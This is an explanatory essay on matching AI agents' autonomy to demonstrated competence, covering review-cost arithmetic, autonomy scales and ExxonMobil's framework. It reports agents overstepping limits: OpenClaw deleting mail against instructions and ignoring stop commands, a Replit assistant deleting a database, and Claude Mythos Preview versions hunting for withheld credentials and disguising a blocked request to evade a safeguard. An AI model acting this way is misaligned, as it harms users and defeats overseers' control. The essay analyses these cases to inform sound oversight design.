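# Matching the autonomy granted to AI agents to their demonstrated competence

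## What autonomy means for an AI agent, and how it can exceed competence

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions in an environment. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can send emails, change files or pay out money. An agent's autonomy is how much of this it is allowed to do alone, and whoever sets it up chooses the level. Some people have the agent propose every action and wait for approval, while others let it run overnight and review the results in the morning. One proposal for preventing accidents is to increase an agent's autonomy only as far as evidence of its competence supports. This is harder to apply than it sounds, partly because people often don't distinguish between "capable", "competent", "has access" and "autonomous" in ordinary conversation.

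The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the basic reason autonomy matters. When a system only writes, a person can catch its mistakes before they take effect. An agent acts directly, so a failure can cause harm before anyone can step in.

### How an agent works

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "AI agent", even among the leading companies. It cites OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's wording makes independence part of what an agent is, so a system that stops for approval at every step would hardly qualify, and it would make little sense to ask how independent an agent should be. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a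 study of how people use the company's models, avoids this problem by defining an agent more broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. How far a person stays involved is then a separate question, and the answer varies by deployment.

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, run in a loop by ordinary code called scaffolding. The model takes in text and outputs text. On each turn, the scaffolding gives the model the goal, a record of what has happened so far, and a list of tools, which are operations such as reading an email, transferring funds or deleting a file. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and fills in the details. The scaffolding runs the call, which changes the environment or returns information, then adds the result to the record and starts the next turn.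 The context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, limits how long the record can grow.

Yan points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) that a tool call is only a request until software carries it out, so a separate program can intercept the call and allow it, block it, or hold it for a person to review.

In an invented example, a shop's refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day, most for about $40 and a few for up to $2,000. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model issues one call to look up the order, a second to fetch the refund policy and a third to return $40 to the customer's card, then messages the customer. That takes four turns of the loop, and the third moves money. If the agent wrongly pays one request in a hundred, the shop makes ten bad refunds a day, and nobody notices them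 unless the shop has arranged for someone to check. At that same error rate, the ten bad refunds cost $400 if they are for $40 each and $20,000 if they are for $2,000 each.

### Capability, competence, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, whether or not anyone allows it to. Competence is what people have seen it do reliably. Demonstrating competence takes evidence that the agent does a stated kind of task acceptably, at a stated rate, under stated conditions. Suppose the refund agent once resolved a disputed $2,000 order with three partial shipments in a sales demonstration. The shop would learn something about the agent's capability, but almost nothing about how the next hundred such orders will go.

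Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and that a weaker one can be very reliable within a narrow range of work. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored reliability separately from accuracy. Reliability is roughly how consistently an agent performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed but reliability improved only a little.

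Longer tasks widen the gap between an agent's autonomy and its competence. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, who said that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. If the steps fail independently and nothing corrects errors along the way, the chance of completing all 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

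Permission is a technically enforced grant of access to a tool, a set of data or a type of action. If the shop writes "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions but the payment system accepts any amount, the agent has permission to refund $2,000. The agent may well follow the instruction on most days, but nothing outside the model enforces it.

An agent usually also has permission to do more than its user has asked for. Users seldom list the actions that are off-limits, so the agent has to infer them from context. It overreaches when it takes steps nobody sanctioned, and it can do harm this way even if it finishes the job. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overreach as a problem of authorization rather than capability, and measures it on harmless requests with no attacker involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overreached in none of the matched scenarios that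 contained a declaration of consent, but in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed the declaration, although its skills were the same in both cases.

An AI agent's autonomy is the extent to which people have set it up to operate without human involvement. This definition follows Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make for any given set of abilities, and sorts it into five levels by the role left to the user. Even a very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

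Two agents from their essay show how reach and autonomy vary independently. The first has little reach but high autonomy. Its only tool is a calculator, and it cannot browse the web, but it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums with no one watching. The second has wide reach but low autonomy, because it has many tools but stops to get the user's feedback before it goes on. Neither is especially alarming. If the calculator agent goes wrong, it produces wrong sums, which can be serious depending on who uses them, while a person has a chance to stop a bad step by the other agent. The risk is greater when an agent has wide reach and nobody checks its steps. The shop could set up its refund agent in any of these three ways. It could let the agent read orders and draft replies all night unattended, refund any amount once a clerk has approved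 it, or refund any amount without approval.

There is some evidence from actual use that autonomy does not simply follow capability. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. The typical stretch lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases. If capability alone were responsible, the length should have jumped with each new model, so the company suspects that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and a better product all contributed.

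Anthropic also concludes that people give agents less latitude than the models could handle, which would be a mismatch in the safe direction. That may be right, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites a test by METR, an independent evaluator, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that this result is not directly comparable with its own data on how people use agents. A 50% success rate also shows that a model is capable of a task, but few people would consider it reliable enough to let an agent handle their customers' money unsupervised. Anthropic's data on its own staff supports the conclusion better. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

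### The inbox incident of February 2026

In one well-known case, an agent had more autonomy than its competence justified. Summer Yue directs alignment work, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles chores such as email and calendars. It had worked for weeks in a test inbox, as Goldman reported in Fortune. Yue then used it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and ended her request with "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

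The agent began deleting mail. Yue repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, in different words. Landymore quotes her messages in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, and the last is in capitals. The agent kept deleting mail until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. Accounts of the damage differ a little. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent wrote afterward that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

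OpenClaw probably lost Yue's instruction to wait when it compacted its record of the session. The instruction was part of the chat, so it sat in the same record as everything else the agent had read. The contents of the real inbox, which was large, filled the context window, and OpenClaw then replaced the older parts of the record with a shorter version, as agents commonly do. The shorter version probably kept the task of clearing old mail but omitted the order to wait. This explanation comes from Yue and from readers who recognized the pattern. It conflicts with the agent's own account, because when Yue asked afterward whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. But a language model's later account of its own behavior is poor evidence of what its record contained at the time, and the other details are consistent with compaction.

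The weeks on the test inbox were real evidence that the agent was competent with a small mailbox of unimportant mail. Yue took them as evidence that it could handle a large mailbox that mattered. When another engineer asked whether she had been testing the agent on purpose, she called it a rookie mistake and wrote that she had become overconfident because the workflow had run well on her "toy inbox". The mistake was easy to make because the task, the tools and the wording of the safeguard were the same. The difference that mattered was the size of the inbox, which few people would have thought of as a safety question. If the test inbox never filled the context window, more weeks of testing on it could not have shown what happens when the window fills.

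The agent had permission to delete mail from the real inbox all along, and the only restraint was a sentence in the chat. Yan concludes from the case that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may step in too late once the agent is running. Yue believed she had set the agent's autonomy low, but when the instruction dropped out of the record, the agent was in effect running at high autonomy without anyone having decided that it should.

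One anecdote proves little about how often this happens, but there are others. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider pattern as an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection either. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, brought up Yue's inbox at a trade fair in Barcelona. She argued that if someone in Yue's job has problems, everybody has to ask how to test these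 systems well enough to delegate to them.

The incident with Yue's inbox was an accident. Nobody attacked the inbox, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the agent had an aim of its own. Accidents from incompetence are only one kind of AI risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mistakes, where a system causes harm without knowing that it will, from misuse, where the user wants the harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. It puts better capabilities first among its remedies for mistakes. Better capabilities don't help with the other two, because they make a system more dangerous when a criminal uses it or when it has the wrong goal. Accidents from incompetence should therefore decrease as agents improve, though perhaps not quickly or completely. Reliability has lagged behind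 accuracy so far. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is random and how much is consistent, and they judge that scale alone seems unlikely to remove the random part. They expect that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehavior.

The shop could repeat Yue's mistake without noticing. Suppose it tries the refund agent for a month on requests under $50, finds hardly any errors, and then hands over the whole queue. Large claims differ from small ones in that they may involve several shipments, a long correspondence, or a customer who has worked out what to write to get paid. A month of small requests is little evidence of how the agent will handle them. On the day of the switch, the agent's permissions and autonomy both extend to claims of $2,000, but it has been tested only on requests under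 $50.

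## The rule that autonomy should not exceed demonstrated competence

Under the rule that would have stopped the shop, an agent may act alone on a given task in a given setting only where evidence shows that its expected errors are acceptable given the stakes. Because the rule is tied to a task and a setting, a month of handling $40 refunds does not qualify the agent to handle $2,000 refunds alone. "Expected errors" covers both how often the agent goes wrong and how much harm each error does. A mediocre agent may therefore work alone on tasks where mistakes do little harm, and even an excellent one may have to wait for approval when the potential harm is greater.

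The rule sets only an upper limit on autonomy, so a shop with a well-tested agent can still have a clerk approve every refund. An agent within that limit can also cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a malicious user can exploit a system with little autonomy, and a well-meaning user can act on its bad advice.

### When a review pays for itself

"Acceptable" is vague, but in simple cases arithmetic can replace it. Let p be the chance that an action contains a harmful error, L the loss if the error goes through, d the share of errors a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss per action is p × L. If a person reviews the action first, the shop pays c and still loses money on the errors the reviewer misses, for a total of c + (1 − d) × p × L. Review is the cheaper choice when

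d × p × L > c

or in words, when the loss that a review can expect to prevent is more than the review costs.

Suppose the refund agent makes a harmful error 1% of the time, a clerk catches 80% of those errors, and a review costs $1. On a $40 refund, the review prevents $0.32 of expected loss, so the shop should let the agent pay. On a $2,000 refund it prevents $16, so a clerk should review it first. The break-even point is a $125 refund. To pay $2,000 refunds alone, the agent would need an error rate below one in 1,600, which a few hundred error-free refunds can't establish.

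*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives almost the same rule for software that reads financial documents. It replaces the catch rate with r, the chance that an item is wrong after review, so review is worth its cost when p is greater than r + c/L. This version makes it easier to see that review can do harm when reviewers introduce errors of their own. If the agent alone gets 0.4% of refunds wrong, and 0.5% are wrong after a clerk checks them, review makes things worse even if it costs nothing.

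A review also costs more than the clerk's wages. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts a fee for each answer a person gives and a cost for each period the agent waits. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the delay each review causes for everything else in the reviewer's queue. If a held refund costs the shop another $2 in follow-up calls and annoyed customers, c is $3 and the break-even point rises to $375.

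For any batch of similar actions, the formula recommends reviewing all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that reviewing only some can be better when errors spread because later unreviewed actions build on earlier ones. In its example, about a fifth of an agent's actions should be reviewed when the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and 92% when the harm is 0.8 of that cost. These figures come from a conceptual model with an assumed rate of spread, so only the general pattern is useful. That pattern matters more for a coding agent, which builds on its own work, than for an agent that pays separate refunds.

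### Where the arithmetic fails

The agent and the reviewer may find the same cases hard. Multiplying the agent's average error rate by the reviewer's average miss rate then underestimates the share of actions with an error that escapes review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI models that write and check software, corrects for this by adding the covariance of the two rates, which is positive when both are high on the same cases.

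Suppose 10% of refund requests are hard. The agent errs on 5.5% of the hard ones and 0.5% of the rest, which still averages 1%. The clerk misses 80% of the errors on hard requests and about 13% of those on the rest, which averages 20%. Then 0.5% of refunds go out wrong, rather than the 0.2% that multiplying the averages gives. The clerk catches only half of the agent's errors, because most of them fall on the hard requests, where the clerk is weakest. Replacing the clerk with a second AI model may not help, because Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

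Errors can also cluster. An average error rate of 1% could mean ten bad refunds every day, or 99 days without errors followed by a day when every refund is wrong because somebody posted a message that fools the agent. The formula gives the same expected loss in both cases, but a small shop might survive only the steady losses.

When the possible loss is catastrophic, the result depends on multiplying a huge L by a tiny p that nobody has measured. The formula also compares only acting alone with acting after review. On a $2,000 refund, the errors the clerk misses cost an average of $4, which the shop can accept. If an error could kill someone, the errors a reviewer misses might still be intolerable, and the sensible choice would be to keep the agent off the task.

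Finally, L depends on whose losses count. If the agent wrongly refuses a valid $40 claim, the customer loses $40 and the shop keeps it. If only the shop's losses count, the formula never justifies reviewing such refusals, even though the customer didn't agree to bear the risk. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an agent, requires an organization to consider harms to outsiders as well. It also keeps any consent needed from those people separate from the organization's own decision to go ahead.

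### Can people set autonomy separately from capability?

The rule assumes that people can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capability, and that agents make fewer errors as they become more competent. It also assumes that tests can show in advance whether an agent is competent, which Yue's test inbox failed to do. Finally, it assumes that human review helps, which depends on who reviews and how.

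People can give an agent less autonomy than it can handle. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Separating Capability from Permission* that two systems deployed at ExxonMobil run one level below their assessed capability. Conversely, Feng and colleagues note that a fairly weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

Autonomy is hard to keep at the level someone has set. By default, Claude Code users must approve every action. Anthropic found that newer users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by the time they have used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't simply stopped watching. But on the company's interface for outside developers, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only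 67% on complex ones. If harder tasks bring more errors, complex tasks should get more human involvement than simple ones. The lower involvement may not have been deliberate, since approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

A capable agent may also get around the limits. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes earlier versions that searched a computer's process memory for credentials that staff had withheld. In several cases they obtained access. In another case, a safeguard stopped a version from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the request, and a second safeguard stopped that too. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to bypass restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. Even so, autonomy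 is separate from capability only while the agent cannot defeat the safeguards that enforce its limits, and greater capability makes that harder to guarantee.

### Do errors matter less as competence rises?

A more competent agent makes fewer errors on the same work, but it is usually given harder work, where errors can do more harm. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because clients hire the guide for harder climbs. The model acted recklessly less often than earlier models, but the consequences tended to be worse when it did. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, it ended all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings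 to be careful.

The same thing could happen to the shop on a smaller scale. Its present agent errs on 1% of $40 refunds, an expected loss of $0.40 each. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate to 0.25%, and the shop therefore lets it handle $2,000 claims. The expected loss rises to $5 per refund, 12.5 times as much, even though the agent errs only a quarter as often. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the errors, since Anthropic notes that more capable models often choose methods that the average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder.

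Anthropic's evidence is a few dozen incidents inside one company, nearly all involving model versions that Anthropic later retrained. This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that total harm falls as competence rises, though it doesn't establish that harm increases. The shop should redo the calculation before it hands over the large claims.

### The case for never building fully autonomous agents

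Some researchers think that no amount of evidence could justify full autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. The paper examines how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, are affected as people give up control. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more, but the risks to safety, security and privacy also grow.

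Their most specific argument is about security. As long as developers decide what code an agent can reach, they can block dangerous routes, for instance by cutting off communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can open routes the developers didn't foresee. This is a serious problem for the review formula, because nobody can estimate the size of a loss they haven't foreseen, and tests run within the developers' limits are poor evidence about an agent that can get around those limits.

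Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people cross-checked other warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. They argue that people should also keep some control over artificial general intelligence, which some hope would solve problems such as hunger and climate change.

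In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also support a ban, but theirs covers AI that can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. They reject any time limit on the ban because they think some of their arguments will still hold as the technology improves. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues more mildly that full autonomy is premature and could make systems less safe and less effective. Someone who accepts the competence rule could agree with that, since evidence of competence might come later.

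The definition of full autonomy matters a good deal. The top step of Mitchell and colleagues' scale is an agent that creates and executes new code, which on a plain reading includes ordinary coding agents. Their phrase "beyond predefined constraints" is narrower and would exclude a coding agent that software confines to a test environment. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies to them by defending agents that act within a delegated scope, with verified credentials and legal duties to the people they serve. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because an agent confined in this way is not fully autonomous in the narrower sense.

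The missile case is good evidence for independent checks where an error could start a war, but weaker evidence for a ban that covers every use, because the harm from an error varies so much between uses. The refund agent can call only the tools the shop gives it, so neither ban covers it.

### Accountability and reversibility instead of competence

Another view is that an agent's permission to act should depend mainly on who answers for the result and whether anyone can undo it. Zheng and colleagues hold that an agent's autonomy should not exceed the accountability its organization is prepared to accept. Ghanem calls reversibility "the single most important criterion", because an error that can be undone causes only a recoverable loss. Ghanem's other criteria, which do not include how often the agent errs, are the severity of harm, the time available for review, whether an independent check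 exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action.

A practical reason to leave out the error rate is that it is an estimate that may stop being valid when the model or the customers change, whereas the shop can find out today whether it can recall a payment. Ghanem notes that when the Replit assistant deleted the production database, a stored snapshot saved the data, and the vendor's chief executive publicly answered for the deletion.

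Cuneo and colleagues offer a better way to combine these considerations. Before deployment, their method requires demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and the organization's own policy, and an accountable person's decision to accept the remaining risk. They add, "None of these conditions establishes the others." The refund agent might pass every test on $2,000 claims while the shop's contract with its payment company requires an employee to approve them. Or a manager might sign a form accepting the risk without any evidence of what the risk is. Nobody has yet validated the proposed method empirically, but no trial is needed to show that meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others.

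Reversibility affects the review formula, since an error that people can undo has a smaller L. But it can't replace competence, because somebody has to notice and fix each error, and an agent that makes 300 reversible mistakes a day is still a bad agent. The formula doesn't include accountability. The competence rule is therefore best read as a necessary condition for autonomy, and a firm can still refuse autonomy to an agent that has demonstrated its competence.

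### The harm from too little autonomy

Supervision can also do harm. Suppose the shop's 1,000 requests on a typical day include 20 for $2,000 and 980 for $40. Reviewing the 20 large ones costs $20 and prevents an expected $320 of losses. Reviewing the other 980 costs $980 and prevents about $314. If each review takes two minutes, checking everything also takes more than 32 hours of clerks' time a day, while customers wait for their money.

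The clerks might then do worse on the refunds that matter. Ghanem predicts that when volumes are high, auditing a sample of actions afterward catches more errors than approving each one in advance, because people who watch a system that is nearly always right stop checking properly. Ghanem bases this on studies of human attention and presents it as a hypothesis still to be tested. Much of the checking would also cover actions that people can reverse. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible.

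Some work cannot wait for a person. A security team, for example, may need to isolate a computer while it is leaking data, and delay helps the attacker. Ghanem also cites a contest that prohibited human involvement, the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted in software and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

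The formula can account for all this if c includes delay and lost benefits. The rule is still cautious, because an agent without evidence stays under supervision, and an agent that never acts alone produces no evidence of how it does alone. For inexpensive, reversible actions, this caution can cost more than it saves. The shop could let the agent pay $40 refunds on its own from the first day and have a clerk audit a sample each evening. Reviewing every refund in advance would cost less only if the agent got more than 3% of them wrong.

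## Levels of autonomy

If a shop lets its AI agent pay $40 refunds alone but leaves $2,000 refunds to a clerk, it has to describe that arrangement in a way that clerks, programmers and managers all understand the same way. This is usually done with a numbered scale, where each autonomy level specifies what the agent may do alone and what is left to a person. Engineers used such scales decades before AI agents existed, and different scales measure different things.

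### From undersea vehicles to cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It presents a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer divide the work, from full human control to full computer control.

A single number can't easily describe a system that automates some parts of a job more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It splits a job into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level of automation. The refund agent could have a high level for gathering information, because it looks up orders unaided, and a low level for carrying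 out the action if a clerk makes every payment.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by the roles of the person and the driving system: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). According to the 2018 edition, the system handles either steering or speed at level 1, and at level 2 it handles both, but a person must supervise. From level 3 up, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. A level 3 system may ask a person to take over when something fails, whereas a level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

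These levels describe the role a designer intends for each party, which may differ from what happens in practice. Under SAE International's definitions, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that existing models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. Yue's role as approver of her agent's deletions likewise existed only in theory. The 2018 edition of SAE's definitions also calls the driving scale descriptive rather than normative, so a level 4 label is not evidence that a car drives well.

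### The user's five roles

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels, L1 to L5, with a single agent whose model, tools and task never change.

At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help with particular steps. The agent may suggest an action, but doesn't carry it out until the user approves. In the shop, a clerk would open the request about the cracked kettle, decide what to check, ask the agent to find the order, and then issue the refund.

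At L2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and do parts of the job, and the user can edit the agent's work directly or take it over at any time. The clerk might leave simple claims to the agent, handle a disputed order personally, and rewrite the agent's half-finished message to a customer.

The user becomes a consultant at L3. The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit its work. The refund agent would work through the queue and ask the clerk, for example, how strict to be with a regular customer who missed the return deadline by two days.

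At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent involves the user only when it needs something like a password, gets stuck, or reaches an action that requires approval. The user can list those actions in advance. The shop, for example, might list every refund above its $125 break-even point. An L3 agent would ask the clerk what to do about a $2,000 claim, while an L4 agent would decide what to do and ask the clerk only to approve or reject it.

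At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the agent's log but cannot give the agent any input. The only control is an emergency switch that stops everything. A clerk who saw the agent preparing one wrong refund would have to shut down the whole queue to prevent it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as a closed test environment, or work so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

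The same label can mean different things on different scales, so anyone who finds "L5" in a contract needs to check which scale it refers to. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts these five levels for government and other regulated work, but at its L5 a person can still intervene. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent cover in their survey, "consultant" is the AI's role, not the user's.

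### Separate scales for capability and permission

The five roles describe the shop's options but not how to choose among them. Zheng and colleagues criticize the scale for this, and their ExxonMobil framework of July 2026 adds a procedure for choosing. The framework gives each system a capability score, C1 to C5, for what the system can do, and an allowed autonomy score, A1 to A5, for what the company lets it do.

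| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizes patterns or returns a result when someone calls it | Does a single task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carries out multi-step work under supervision |
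| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Monitors, adapts and runs a whole operation | Makes and carries out decisions alone under policies that people wrote beforehand |

Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have. A system at capability level C3 can have at most autonomy level A3. They then ask whether the risk at a given level of autonomy is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. ExxonMobil assesses this risk with the questionnaires it already used for other AI projects. If the risk is too high, the reviewers consider a lower level, down to A1. If the system is too risky even at A1, they send it back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications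 to end up between A1 and A3.

One of the company's systems helps engineers who run oil and gas wells and must review about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. It writes and runs its own database queries, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. This puts it at C3, so the company could consider A3, but it holds the system at A2, where the system recommends and engineers make every consequential decision and carry out every action. Nobody can check the system's conclusions against an independent record, and interpreting them often takes an engineer's experience. Many of the actions are also irreversible, such as installing a wrongly sized piece of equipment in a well. At A2, an engineer has a chance to catch a bad recommendation before acting on it.

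A second ExxonMobil system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, scores higher on both scales. It is at C4, and the company allows it A3. An unsupervised repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions. A3 is acceptable here, but not for the well engineers' system, because people can check the repaired data against the true values and undo a bad repair.

The procedure's weak point is the ceiling, because the C levels describe the kinds of work a system can do, not how often it gets the work right. A refund agent that can plan how to handle a complicated claim would rate C4 even if it got a third of such claims wrong. Evidence of competence therefore has to be considered when answering the risk question. The published argument for A2 for the well engineers' system is based on what an error could do and includes no measured error rate. It is a good case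 for caution, but the company can't use it to work out how much better the system would have to get before A3 was safe.

### Cases that strain the scales

Adjacent levels can be almost the same in practice. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. An L5 agent succeeds, while an L4 agent fails only because it stops for an approval that a user could give with a click. The test would rate the L4 agent as safer, though the two carry similar risks.

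How much protection an approval step provides depends on the person approving. The clerk who saves the shop an expected $320 a day by reviewing large claims would save it nothing by approving them unread, though the agent would still be classified as L4. If the user giving approval is the one trying to steal, the step provides no protection.

A single agent can also need several levels at once. The driving standard rates the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car can have level 1 cruise control and a level 3 feature for traffic jams. People seem to think about AI in the same way. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. For coding and testing, developers typically said AI could produce the work if a developer approved it before it took effect. For design and for work with people,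 such as mentoring, they typically said AI should only make suggestions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model, rates AI's autonomy separately in 11 categories of research and development work. It warns that autonomy in a narrow subtask doesn't imply the same autonomy across the category.

The shop should therefore give a level to each type of action rather than to the agent as a whole. "L4" would describe both an agent that asks about every refund over $5 and one that asks only about refunds over $1,500. Even one type of action may need two levels. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. It sends the email without review when its confidence is high; otherwise, an expert reviews the item first.

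Teams of agents cause a different difficulty, because Feng and colleagues count another AI as a possible user. Suppose the refund agent must get a second agent's approval for large refunds. By their definition, the refund agent is at L4 even if no person ever looks at a refund. In that case, the shop should treat the pair as one system running at L5 when limiting autonomy. Safin and Balta similarly say that replacing a person with a sub-agent raises the autonomy of the whole system.

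A team of agents can also be more capable than any of its members. The parts of ExxonMobil's data system are each at C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole at C4. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a simpler rule, giving a team the highest risk rating of any agent in it. This rule misses risks that arise only when the agents work together.

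A narrow, weak agent can run safely with nobody watching, as the calculator agent from the first section does. Such an agent is at L5, and ARC puts every L5 agent in its high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation and perhaps board approval. ExxonMobil's table also restricts it, because a simple tool at C1 can have at most A1, which means a person has to call it each time. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, but the ceiling in their table doesn't allow this. The competence rule handles the case better because it would let a reliable calculator run unattended.

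### One ladder or several dimensions

Critics generally attribute these troubles to a single scale combining things that vary separately. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls Sheridan and Verplank's scale "mind-limiting" because it allows more automation only if human control decreases. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both. Mitchell and colleagues hold the view he objects to, that people cede more control as a system becomes more autonomous.

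They partly describe different kinds of control. If the refund agent pays claims without asking, the clerk loses control over each payment. But the shop could still let the clerk change the spending limit at any moment, freeze a single claim, or cancel a payment any time before midnight. That arrangement is highly automated, yet it gives the clerk more control than an observer at L5, who can only shut the agent down.

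Safin and Balta use a grid instead of a single scale. One axis is autonomy, in the five levels they adapted, and the other is agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect. At the lowest agency level, an agent only reasons about text that someone supplies. At successive levels it can also use safe local tools, read outside sources, and write things that are easy to undo, such as drafts. At the highest level it can take actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

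An agent with high agency and low autonomy is a powerful tool that a person triggers, as when a clerk tells the refund agent to pay. An agent with high autonomy that can only read might scan new laws all day and post summaries for staff. Safin and Balta consider both practical, even under strict rules. They regard an agent with high agency and high autonomy, such as one that files contracts by itself, as the most valuable and the hardest to deploy. They reason that people correct fewer of an agent's mistakes when it works alone, so it should be allowed to do only what the model can handle reliably.

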